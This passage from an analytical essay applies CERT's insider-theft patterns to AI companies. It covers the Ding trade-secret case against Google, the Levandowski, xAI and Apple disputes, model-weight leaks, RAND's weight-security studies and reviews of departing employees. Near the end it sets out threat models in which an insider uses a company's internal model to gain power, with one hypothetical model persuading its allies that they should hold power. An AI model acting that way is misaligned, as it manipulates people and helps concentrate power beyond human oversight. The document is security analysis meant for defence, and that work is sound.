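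Nothing in the public record suggests that Ding was unhappy at Google. Mint reported that his lawyers told the court he had enjoyed his career and thrived in it, but they were asking for a light sentence and so were unlikely to mention a grudge.

The two sides disagreed about how widely Google had shared the documents. The indictment alleges that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, and that some had no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). They argued that the documents therefore weren't trade secrets. The jury rejected that conclusion, but its verdict doesn't establish how many people could open each file.

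Ding's job gave him authorised access to information about both the hardware and the software, and his lawyers argued that almost any job at Google would have done the same. On either account, one engineer could apparently get most of what Ding wanted, so he didn't need accomplices with different access.

### Nineteen months from the first upload to the resignation

Ding began uploading confidential files on 21 May 2022, according to the indictment. About three weeks later, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, sent him emails showing that the company had offered him the job of chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares.

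The order differs from CERT's model of the entitled independent, in which a job offer increases the employee's desire to take the files. The public record doesn't show the reason. Ding may have been discussing the job before those emails, since prosecutors said he had been looking for work in China, or he may have started copying files in case they became useful, as some of CERT's entitled independents did.

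Ding's plans became more definite over the following year. He spent nearly five months in China from late October 2022 and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By early 2023 he was founding his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. Priedeman told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for technical detail. If so, he did at least some of the copying to raise money.

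Most of the uploads ended in the spring of 2023. In late May, Ding applied on Zhisuan's behalf to MiraclePlus, a programme in China that supports start-ups. He pitched the company to investors in Beijing that November. In a document he circulated a few days later, he claimed that Zhisuan had experience with Google's platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Ding planned the theft far more than a month before leaving, as most of CERT's ambitious leaders did, but it may not have been well organised. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). At sentencing less than two weeks later, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

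Both descriptions could be fair. Ding copied files persistently for about a year and apparently did much less to turn them into a product. His lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. CERT's figures record when planning began, so they can't distinguish someone like Ding from a person who had planned every step.

The dates also matter for employers that review what departing staff have copied in their last month. Such a review would have covered a small upload by Ding on 2 December 2023 but missed his earlier uploads, which included more than 1,000 files. It would also have covered the period when he downloaded the stolen material from his cloud account to his own computer, though Google couldn't necessarily have seen him do that.

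### What he concealed from Google

Ding had signed an employment agreement promising to keep Google's information confidential, keep no copies when he left, and avoid outside work that conflicted with Google's business. This is close to what CERT calls an IP agreement, although the indictment doesn't quote a clause about who owns an employee's work. He never told Google about his role at Rongshu or Zhisuan.

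Google noticed the December upload within six days. Ding allegedly told its investigator that he didn't intend to leave and signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and deleted any non-public information. He didn't mention the files he had been uploading since 2022. Six days after signing, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

These lies fit loop R3, in which a successful lie reduces the insider's fear. If Google believed the statement, Ding had more time. He still had access to Google's network when he resigned on 26 December.

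Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

Loop B2 describes this sort of exposure. A founder has to approach investors, and any of them might know someone at his old company. Google didn't learn of the pitch until 35 days after he gave it, more than 19 months after the first upload. CERT expects an ambitious leader to create extra opportunities for discovery, but here they came too late to prevent the theft.

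### Who else was involved?

While Ding was in China in December 2023, another employee allegedly scanned Ding's badge at Google's offices on three days to make it look as if Ding was at work. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for the favour. NDTV Profit, citing the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, identifies the employee as an intern.

This probably doesn't make the intern a recruited insider. The scans hid Ding's trip, and he had finished most of the copying months earlier. The published accounts don't suggest that the intern knew about the stolen files, and prosecutors didn't allege that any colleague helped Ding copy them.

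Ding's other associates were outside Google. Chhabria referred to a business partner in China who was forming Zhisuan with Ding, and the company had employees by November 2023. Rongshu's chief executive had recruited Ding for a job, but the indictment doesn't allege that Rongshu asked him for Google's documents. MiraclePlus could hardly have prompted the main uploads, because Ding applied to it only after they ended.

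He therefore resembles the founders among CERT's foreign cases more than the employees recruited by outsiders. Under the rule in CERT's 2011 note, the Chinese beneficiary alone would have made him an ambitious leader. The 2013 study looked at what the foreign organisation did, and by that standard either classification is reasonable. He planned and deceived like a leader, but a security team looking for accomplices among his colleagues would apparently have found none.

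### Why the judge reversed the espionage convictions

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Both charges require proof that he stole trade secrets, and economic espionage also requires proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body that acts for one or is controlled by one.

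Prosecutors had evidence that Ding hoped to work with the Chinese state. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai and wrote that his product would help China build computing infrastructure up to an international standard. His presentations to investors cited Chinese policies encouraging AI development. An internal Zhisuan memo from December named government agencies and universities as possible customers.

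All of this came months after the uploads. Prosecutors had told the jury that the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, so they had to show what Ding intended during that period. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October.

Assistant US Attorney Casey Boome argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding already had the plan to work with Chinese state bodies in May 2022. Priedeman, also for the prosecution, argued that Ding's download of the documents to his own computer in December 2023 was part of the same continuing crime, which would have put the theft closer in time to the evidence of intent. Chhabria answered that the theft was complete by April and that the government had never told the jury that the December download was a theft.

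Later that month he upheld the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that, during the uploads, Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. He thought that by late 2023 Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

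The acquittal means only that the evidence couldn't prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding wanted to help the Chinese state in 2022. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that prosecutors usually prove this kind of intent through communications, payments or a documented relationship. A founder who plans to sell to government customers one day may have none of these when he copies the files.

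CERT's category of implicit recruitment requires much less, and the researchers often had to infer an insider's wish to help a foreign beneficiary from who stood to gain. Ding's case shows a weakness in this inference, because an insider can choose his beneficiary after the theft. A researcher would have recorded a theft on behalf of China's government after reading the Justice Department's January announcement, but a theft for a start-up after reading the August ruling.

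### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint and NDTV Profit report the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports it as $2,500.

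Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. NDTV Profit reports that the standard sentencing range was zero to six months and that Chhabria thought this too low for what Ding had done. Federal sentencing guidelines raise the range as the financial loss grows, so a range this low suggests the court attributed little measurable loss to the theft. That is hard to reconcile with the testimony of the government's experts, who said the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google over ten years. The documents may have been very valuable to a company able to use them, even if Ding's own company never used them.

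Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges against Ding. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026) reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. If the government wins its appeal, the legal account of who the theft was for could change again.

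On 19 October, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023. That period leaves out more than seven months of Ding's earlier uploads. The sanctions are an executive branch decision, so they don't show that a court accepted the department's view of the companies.

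The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan money for a share of the company. MiraclePlus denies investing in it, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The indictment differs slightly from both accounts, alleging that Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 to give 7% of Zhisuan to a company affiliated with MiraclePlus in exchange for capital. China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

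### Levandowski's new company

Levandowski also stole trade secrets from Google, but his case concerned self-driving cars. He was a leading engineer on the project that became Waymo, and he left in January 2016 to found Otto, a self-driving lorry company that Uber bought later that year. The US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail For Trade Secret Theft From Google* (2020) reports that he pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts. The court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay $756,499.22 in restitution. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

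Levandowski admitted to less than Waymo had alleged. He admitted taking an internal document that tracked the project's progress, intending to use it to benefit himself and Uber. In a civil suit against Uber, Waymo had alleged that he copied about 14,000 files some six weeks before he resigned. The companies settled in 2018 before a jury could decide the case, and because Levandowski pleaded guilty, no criminal court ruled on the other 32 counts.

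He had a better claim to authorship than Ding, since he had helped lead the work from its early years. CERT's loop R2 could plausibly describe how he felt about it. But he also had a new business and a large company interested in it, which are typical of an ambitious leader. CERT's two models overlap, so he could fit both.

Several colleagues followed Levandowski from Google to Otto. Waymo alleged that some of them had taken files too, but prosecutors charged only him. Engineers often leave together to start a company, and those who join may bring only their experience. If his colleagues took no files, Levandowski stole alone while leading a business, much as Ding did.

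It is also hard to say who led the theft if Uber wanted the information. Levandowski's admission shows whom he meant to benefit, but it doesn't establish that Uber asked him for the document. Waymo sued and tried to prove that Uber was responsible, but the case settled without deciding that question.

### Li and xAI's suit against OpenAI

xAI, the company that develops the Grok models, sued Xuechen Li in August 2025. Li had been one of its early engineers. The company alleged that he copied confidential files days before he resigned, after he had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of his xAI shares. It also alleged that he tried to hide what he had done. Li denies the allegations.

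In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Courts issue orders like this to prevent possible harm while a case continues, so the order doesn't establish that he took anything or that OpenAI received it.

If xAI's account is right, Li received a job offer, copied material shortly before leaving, and moved to a competitor, which is very close to CERT's entitled independent pattern. He had worked on xAI's models, so some of the material might have been partly his own work. The lawsuit is about what he copied, so it is unlikely to show whether he felt entitled to it. The alleged concealment is less typical of the pattern, but some of CERT's entitled independents also lied.

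If OpenAI had asked for the files, Li would be a recruited insider, and OpenAI, or someone working there, would be the leader. xAI made roughly this argument in a separate suit, accusing OpenAI of hiring xAI employees to obtain xAI's trade secrets.

A judge dismissed that suit with prejudice on 15 June 2026 because xAI had failed to connect OpenAI to the alleged theft. xAI can appeal, but it can't file the same claims again. The ruling didn't clear Li, because a new employer can be innocent of a theft that its recruit committed. But it leaves no established basis for treating OpenAI as the leader.

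This distinction is likely to matter in many disputes between AI companies, which hire from a small pool of people and often want someone because of what he did at a rival. A generous offer can therefore encourage an engineer to bring files with him even if the recruiter never mentions them. CERT's entitled independent model allows for this because it doesn't require the new employer to know about the theft.

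### Apple's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and alleged an organised effort to solicit confidential information from its employees. OpenAI denies this and filed counterclaims in November. The dispute concerns hardware, so it has little to do with model weights or training methods.

Among these AI company cases, Apple's allegation most closely matches CERT's ambitious leader pattern. It involves an outside organisation recruiting several insiders for its own purposes, whereas Ding apparently copied his files alone.

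But the match depends entirely on claims that OpenAI disputes. Even if several people moved from Apple to OpenAI and some took files, Apple would still have to show that OpenAI asked for the information or knowingly accepted it. Otherwise, those who took files could be entitled independents who happened to choose the same employer. xAI's suit failed for lack of a similar connection, though Apple may have different evidence.

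### Has anyone stolen model weights?

No court in these cases has found that someone took an AI model's weights. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review of AI risks by international experts, stated that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025.

People have leaked model weights, however. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early-access customer had leaked a version of an old model.

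The *International AI Safety Report* presumably doesn't count these as thefts because the developers had already given the weights to people outside the company. CERT might count the Mistral leak as a theft, because it treats business partners as insiders and the customer's employee apparently misused his authorised access. But he doesn't fit either pattern well, because he seems to have given the model away, with no new job, business or sponsor that we know of.

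Most of the new evidence from 2026 concerns other ways of gaining an advantage in AI. Ding's conviction confirmed a theft of know-how. The Next Web reports that the White House has accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. It can reproduce some of the existing model's abilities without anyone copying its weights, so it doesn't require an insider. The Next Web also reports prosecutions over exports of chips and servers, the equipment for running models.

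The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no insider has stolen weights. A company that discovered such a theft might want to keep it quiet, and most insider events in CERT's 2010 survey never reached the police or the courts. Google found most of Ding's uploads only after it learned about his company and searched its own records. An insider who copied weights but made no public use of them would give his employer less reason to look.

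## Which pattern would the theft of model weights or know-how follow?

The pattern depends mainly on whether one person can both obtain the asset and use it. An ambitious leader is more likely if the thief needs colleagues who have access he lacks, or an organisation that can use what he takes. The table compares model weights with two forms of know-how: code and documents, and what a researcher remembers.

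| | Model weights | Code and documents | What a researcher remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might feel like the author | a large team, and perhaps a few senior people | the people who wrote them | the person who had the idea or ran the experiments |
| Who has access | some researchers, executives and technical staff | many researchers and engineers | the researcher and anyone he has told |
| Size | about a terabyte or more | from a few lines to a very large codebase | often small enough to explain in conversation |
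| What a thief needs to use it | specialised hardware and software | computing power, data and skilled staff | computing power, data and skilled staff |

CERT didn't study AI researchers, so the row on authorship is inference. The row on access would vary from one company to another.

### Who would feel like the author?

A researcher who has spent a year on a training method can point to the code he wrote and the experiments he ran. He could easily come to feel that he owns the method, as an employee does with a particular product in CERT's loop R2. The loop fits model weights less well, because a training run combines his method with many other people's work and with data and computing power that his employer paid for. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

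A sense of entitlement to weights fits loop R1 more easily, because the loop concerns what the whole group has made. A co-founder or head of research may believe, perhaps correctly, that the model wouldn't exist without him. Few employees are in that position, but those few are also the most likely to have wide access.

A researcher's memory is the hardest of the three to separate from the person. He remembers his own ideas, his colleagues' results and the experiments that failed, and after a few years he may not know whose idea was whose. Some of what he knows is general skill that he is free to use in his next job. CERT's definition of theft requires intentional misuse of access, so someone who gets better at his work and changes employers hasn't stolen anything, even if his old employer loses an advantage.

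### Who can reach it?

People can work with a model without being able to copy it. RAND considered five settings in which a company has to protect weights: training, research, the company's own use, a public service, and another organisation's premises. People in each setting need the model to run, but most don't need to read the full weights. A researcher, for example, can question a model and study its answers through an interface without having access to the weights file.

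Companies don't publish how many of their staff could copy the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical future theft from a company that limits access to "a moderate number of researchers and executives". That is an assumption made for a planning exercise, but it seems reasonable.

Some of the people near the weights may work for a company other than the model's developer. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, notes that companies serve their models from rented chips and shared data centres in many places, and treats this as one reason why running a model is riskier than training it. A data centre technician could therefore be an insider in CERT's sense.

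Know-how has to circulate more widely than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A small research team can keep some of these to itself, but engineers and support staff have to know many others to apply them. The same technique may appear in code, design documents, messages and a presentation to executives. One employee may therefore be able to collect a great deal without help, as Ding apparently did.

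Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that a company's own AI tools could show employees material they aren't authorised to see. A coding assistant that can search the whole codebase might answer a question using another team's secret work. This could weaken the link between divided access and recruitment, because an insider who can get other teams' work through an AI tool has less reason to recruit anyone.

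### What would a thief need in order to use it?

A model with a trillion parameters, or learned numbers, takes up about a terabyte if each number is stored in one byte. Storing a terabyte is cheap, but a model only runs at a useful speed if its weights are held in the memory of specialised chips. If each chip had 100 gigabytes of memory, the weights would fill ten chips, leaving no room for the calculations.

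RAND identified only two other things that someone with stolen weights would need to run the model. One is computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The other is the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which a thief might be able to work out from the weights. With both, the thief could use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

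*CloakLM* describes the marginal cost of serving a stolen model as "negligible". That is fair relative to the cost of training one, but a company with millions of customers would still need a great many chips. A small group could rent enough hardware to use a model for its own purposes. Whether the thief needs an organisation therefore depends on what they want to do with the model.

Stolen know-how takes longer to use than stolen weights, because the thief still has to train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before it was published could have improved every language model they trained afterwards, provided they had the computing power, data and engineers to train one.

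These requirements are large even for an efficient developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, a figure that excludes earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that it has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

Weights are most useful to an organisation that has the hardware to run a frontier model but can't train one as good, while know-how is most useful to one that already trains large models and wants to do it better. A researcher leaving one leading AI company for another would usually be joining an organisation that already trains large models, so he'd have more reason to take know-how than weights.

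He could also use methods more discreetly than weights. An engineer can suggest a technique in a meeting at his new company without explaining where he learned it, and his manager may honestly believe that he thought of it himself. If he ran his old employer's model on dozens of the new company's chips, colleagues would almost certainly ask what it was. Someone at the new company would probably have to approve the use of stolen weights, and would then be part of the scheme. This is inference, but it is a substantial reason to expect weights and know-how to follow different patterns.

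### RAND's study and what followed

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study, including security staff at AI companies, national security officials and two specialists in insider threats. The study listed 38 methods, in nine categories, that could contribute to a theft of weights, and estimated how feasible each would be for attackers with different resources. Most were technical, but one category covered human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired.

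The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, supply chains and the abilities of the best-resourced states. Their agreement is some evidence of the insider risk, but it rests largely on experience with other kinds of secrets.

RAND sorted attackers by resources into five classes:

- amateurs with up to $1,000 for an operation;
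- individual professionals with up to $10,000;
- criminal groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and insiders;
- leading state-sponsored groups, with about 100 people and up to $10 million;
- the top priorities of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

It put insiders in the same class as criminal groups because a company would have to spend about as much to defend against either, although an insider has far less money and more access. An entitled independent would belong in that class too. An insider working for a foreign intelligence service would combine his access with the resources of the fourth or fifth class. The classes therefore reflect how much help an insider has, which is one practical difference between CERT's patterns, but they don't explain why he takes part.

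Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended this work to know-how, drawing on 20 experts and a workshop held in May 2025. Their list has 44 methods, and the additions include risks from former employees and from outsiders who draw information out of staff in conversation. Workshop participants consistently treated human intelligence as the highest priority, which makes sense because people carry know-how in their heads.

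*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations. It ranks hardware that protects weights and other sensitive material while in use fourth in importance, and tamper-resistant modules for storing weights eighth. It also proposes vetting staff with access to sensitive AI capabilities. If companies adopt the hardware measures, fewer individuals will be able to copy a model, and the balance between the two patterns will shift.

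### Why stealing weights might take a leader

Limits on access are the first reason to expect an ambitious leader. If a company sets up its systems so that nobody can copy the weights alone, at least two people have to cooperate, and somebody has to bring them together.

The beneficiary also has to be able to run the model. A government, or a large company that has fallen behind, could supply the hardware and would have reason to pay well for something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. An employee with no sponsor could run the model only on a small scale. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, a foreign power obtains the weights of a highly capable model, probably with help from a company insider, and uses the model to try to build more powerful ones. In CERT's terms, the foreign power is the leader and the employee is a recruited insider.

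A sponsor could also persuade an employee to steal weights he doesn't feel are his, by offering him money, a senior job or the chance to help a country he cares about.

But this argument supports an outside sponsor more strongly than a team of insiders. If one employee can copy the weights, a sponsor has good reason to recruit only that employee, since each extra person could report the plan. CERT would still classify the case under the ambitious leader pattern, but the company would see one employee behaving much like a lone thief, and there might be no meetings between colleagues or group resignation for it to notice.

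The sponsor might not need an insider. It could hire researchers openly, attack the company's systems from outside, or distil the public model. The difficulty of using weights is therefore better evidence of who would benefit from a theft than of how often anyone would attempt one.

### Why a senior researcher might act alone

Most of the thieves in CERT's cases already had authorised access to what they took. A senior researcher at an AI company might be in the same position. He may have helped design the model, supervised its training and had a legitimate reason to work directly with the weights.

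He is also the employee most likely to feel entitled through loop R1. If his company refuses to let him lead the next project and a rival offers him the job he wanted, he doesn't need to recruit anyone or find a sponsor, because the rival already has chips, data and engineers. He would have an offer, a grievance and a sense that the model is partly his, which closely fits CERT's account of the entitled independent.

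RAND's lower security levels partly support this argument. The second level consists mostly of good standard practice applied throughout a company. It isn't meant to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Reducing the number of people with authorised access becomes a central aim only at the third level. A trusted researcher at a company below that level might not need anyone's help.

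The weakest step is the assumption that a rival would want the weights. A leading company has its own model, and using a competitor's would expose it to a ruinous lawsuit. It might still learn from examining the weights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. But the researcher could explain many of those techniques himself, so bringing the weights as well would gain him little and greatly increase his risk.

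Some of CERT's entitled independents took material just in case, and a researcher might take model weights for the same reason. The weights would lose value quickly, however. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, two years after the theft a developer could match the stolen model with about an eighth of the computing power. That doesn't rule out the theft, because people keep things they have no use for, but notes would be more useful to a researcher's career.

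### Administrators

None of the 48 thieves CERT studied used an administrator's privileged access. At an AI company, however, administrators may be able to reach model weights because they maintain the machines that store and run them. Some infrastructure and security engineers may also be able to reach them.

Most of the thieves in CERT's cases understood the product they stole and could use it in their next job. An administrator at a software company usually had less use for its source code than the programmers did. Model weights are different because the buyer depends less on the thief's expertise. An administrator who couldn't explain how the company trained its model could still supply the weights.

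Protecting weights from researchers could also make administrators a larger share of the insider risk. If a company gives its scientists an interface instead of the file, the people who can still copy the weights will mostly be the technical staff who run the protected systems. They are less likely to feel like authors of the model, so loops R1 and R2 would explain little about their behaviour. An outsider could still recruit one of them. That theft would be organised as in the leader pattern, but the administrator would not match CERT's profile of the person who takes the material. An administrator who acted alone and then looked for a buyer would fit neither pattern well.

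This is an inference from how access works, not a finding about AI companies, but it makes CERT's figure of zero poor evidence that administrators pose little risk to model weights.

### People who want to publish a model

An employee might take a model because he believes everyone should have it. Many people in AI sincerely hold that view about models in general. In another scenario from Wasil and colleagues, a company's executives publish its model weights because they consider open release essential to science and innovation. This isn't theft because the executives have the authority to publish, but an employee elsewhere could share their beliefs without having that authority.

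Publishing the weights would remove most of the practical obstacles to using them. The thief wouldn't need a sponsor, a new employer or enough chips to run the model, because other people could run it on their own chips. He also wouldn't need to feel that the model was his own work. The earlier leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models show that people will pass weights on without an obvious commercial reason, although nobody has established that either leaker acted on principle.

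Taking a model to publish it would count as theft by CERT's definition, but neither pattern would explain it. In both, the insider, or someone who recruits him, gains from having information others lack, and publishing destroys that advantage.

An employee might also take documents as evidence that a model is dangerous. Wasil and colleagues describe staff who could be in this position, worried about their company's plans but unsure which official to contact. Such an employee would have little reason to take weights, because test results or internal messages could show the danger. Reporting a danger to the authorities may be lawful, so a company shouldn't treat every employee who keeps evidence as a thief.

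Some possible motives have no parallel in CERT's cases. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a hypothetical trusted security engineer who wants to save a model's weights because he has fallen in love with the model.

### People who reveal know-how without meaning to

Know-how can also leave a company without anyone stealing it, because some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough to explain at a party. Participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' workshop gave the example of the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer (the design behind most language models) that relates each word in a text to the others.

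A researcher might reveal something like this at a conference or to a friend at another company. If the friend is deliberately trying to get the information, he acts somewhat like an ambitious leader, but the researcher isn't a willing recruit. The researcher hasn't intentionally misused his access, so CERT wouldn't call him a thief. An employer that sorted every loss of know-how into the two patterns would miss cases like his, which may be more common than deliberate theft.

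Some know-how is less compact. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a brief tuning trick with a complete training system of tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could reproduce from memory. A rival that wanted the whole system would need the files or several of the people who built it.

### The leader who stays

Most of the thieves in CERT's cases took the information elsewhere. Even among the minority who kept stealing for more than a month, about three quarters took it to a new employer and the rest to a side business.

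Someone inside an AI company who wants power may have no reason to take the model elsewhere. The company already has the chips, the engineers and the newest version. If he can make the model serve his own purposes, he can use it without solving the problems a thief would face. He might be an executive who wants to control the company, or a manager who secretly uses its best model to help a political ally.

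*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats this kind of setting as a risk in itself, because models used inside a company can amplify traditional insider threats. A company may also use its most capable model internally before releasing it, so an insider could have access to abilities that nobody outside has. According to the same paper, such a model is probably no easier for outsiders to steal than a public one, and may be harder. Insiders would then have a considerable advantage.

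This person resembles an ambitious leader in wanting something larger than a new job, and he may recruit colleagues to give him access or keep quiet. But he might need fewer recruits than a leader in CERT's cases did. In one of Wasil and colleagues' scenarios, a model gives its allies persuasive reasons why they should have power and why their opponents can't be trusted. A sufficiently capable model could also do technical work that a leader would otherwise need colleagues to do. With fewer recruits, there would be fewer people who might object or report him, so loop B2, in which planning exposes a leader to discovery, would be weaker.

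It is doubtful that this counts as theft. If he never copies the weights or passes information to anyone, he has misused his access without stealing anything confidential. CERT's two patterns weren't designed for such a case, and a company that relied on them would watch for departures and outside contacts even though this insider plans to stay.

### A conditional answer for each asset

If weights are stolen for commercial or political use outside the company, an ambitious leader is the better guess, and a strong one if copying the weights takes more than one person. If a single employee can copy them, the most likely arrangement is probably an outside sponsor with one recruited insider. An entitled independent is possible but less likely, because his next employer would have little use for the weights. If the purpose is publication, neither pattern applies. All of this is inference, since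 no insider theft of frontier weights has been confirmed.

Code and documents are closer to what the thieves in CERT's cases took, so the patterns have more support here. When a researcher takes files from his own project to a rival, as xAI alleges Li did, the entitled independent is the natural pattern to consider first. A leader becomes more likely when the beneficiary is a new company or a foreign organisation that needs a whole system, and when several teams hold the parts. How many people the leader recruits will depend on how well the company has separated those teams. Ding's case shows that someone can plan like a leader and still copy everything himself.

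The know-how in a researcher's memory will usually leave when he changes jobs, often without any theft. If he knowingly gives his new employer specific secrets because he considers them his own, he fits the entitled independent pattern, except that he takes no files. If a company hires several people from one team because each knows a different part of a method, whoever planned the hiring looks more like an ambitious leader, though he may have done nothing illegal.

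## Which safeguards answer each pattern, and do they protect model weights?

Many of the thefts in CERT's cases came to light because a person noticed something odd, rather than through a security alarm. Non-technical employees discovered 72% of the thefts for which Moore and colleagues could identify the discoverer. Some employers learned of the theft from customers or other informants, some from coworkers who reported suspicious behaviour, and others when a new competitor suddenly appeared.

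Technical monitoring may still be useful. Moore and colleagues don't report how many discoverers they identified, so the 72% may rest on only a few cases. CERT's cases also can't include thefts that went unnoticed because the employer had no monitoring system. The cases do suggest that employers should make it easy for ordinary staff to report what they see.

### Why nobody might notice stolen weights

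Some employers learned of a theft only when the insider used what he had taken to market a competing product or win over their customers, as did the man who demonstrated his old employer's software at a trade show. Moore and colleagues point out that discovery this late can still prevent further losses. Similarly, Google found most of Ding's uploads only after it learned that he was promoting his own company.

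Someone who steals model weights may never have to show them to anyone. A government could run the model for its own intelligence work, and a company could use it to help its researchers. Neither use would expose the model to customers who might recognise it. If the thief published the weights, the developer would probably find out quickly, but by then other people would have copies.

Limiting the damage afterwards would also be hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights could pose the same risks as openly released ones, potentially without any of the mitigations. A court can order a former employee to stop selling a product, and his old employer can check whether he obeys, but an order to stop running a model in private, perhaps in another country, would be much harder to enforce. To protect weights, a developer therefore has to prevent the copying or notice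 it as it happens.

An incident at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how long misuse by insiders can go on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used its models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They could get in this way for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

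Nobody took any weights in that incident. If someone had, the quick response would have stopped further access but wouldn't have recovered the copy.

### Reviewing what departing employees have copied

CERT's researchers proposed a procedure for checking employees who are about to leave. New employees agree that the employer owns their work and may review their activity. The personnel department keeps track of who has access to valuable information and tells the IT staff when one of these people resigns or is about to lose their job. The IT staff then examine what that person opened and copied over a set period, including the weeks before they gave notice. If the IT staff find something suspicious, the employer can confront the person at the exit interview.

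In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) tried to work out how long that period should be. CERT had 93 theft cases by then, but only 26 had the right sequence of events and exact dates. For each of these, the researchers counted the days between the insider's last known theft and his departure.

They then looked for a standard curve to fit the 26 numbers, and a geometric distribution fit best. Under this distribution, each day before departure has the same chance, about 2.05%, of being the day of the last theft, given that no theft happened later. The share of last thefts within *d* days of departure is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.0205)^*d*, or about 35% for three weeks and 71% for 60 days. The researchers simulated 1,000 sets of cases from the curve and concluded that a 60-day review could detect almost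 exactly 70% of last thefts.

The curve fits the cases poorly, which weakens that conclusion. If the curve were correct, data this far from it would turn up less than 2% of the time. Simulation can't fix this, since the simulated thieves follow the curve whether or not real ones do. Moore and colleagues accept that the curve could be wrong but argue that it errs towards a longer review than necessary.

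The 2011 cases give them some support, since 56% of those insiders stole something within a month of leaving, while the curve puts only about 46% of last thefts in the final 30 days. But 26 cases would leave a lot of uncertainty even if the curve fitted well. If 18 of the 26 had stolen something in their last 60 days, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 83%.

The 70% figure also depends on reviewers recognising a theft. Moore and colleagues left the question of how to tell theft from ordinary work to later research, and knew of no organisation that had tried the procedure.

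### Thieves who start early or don't leave

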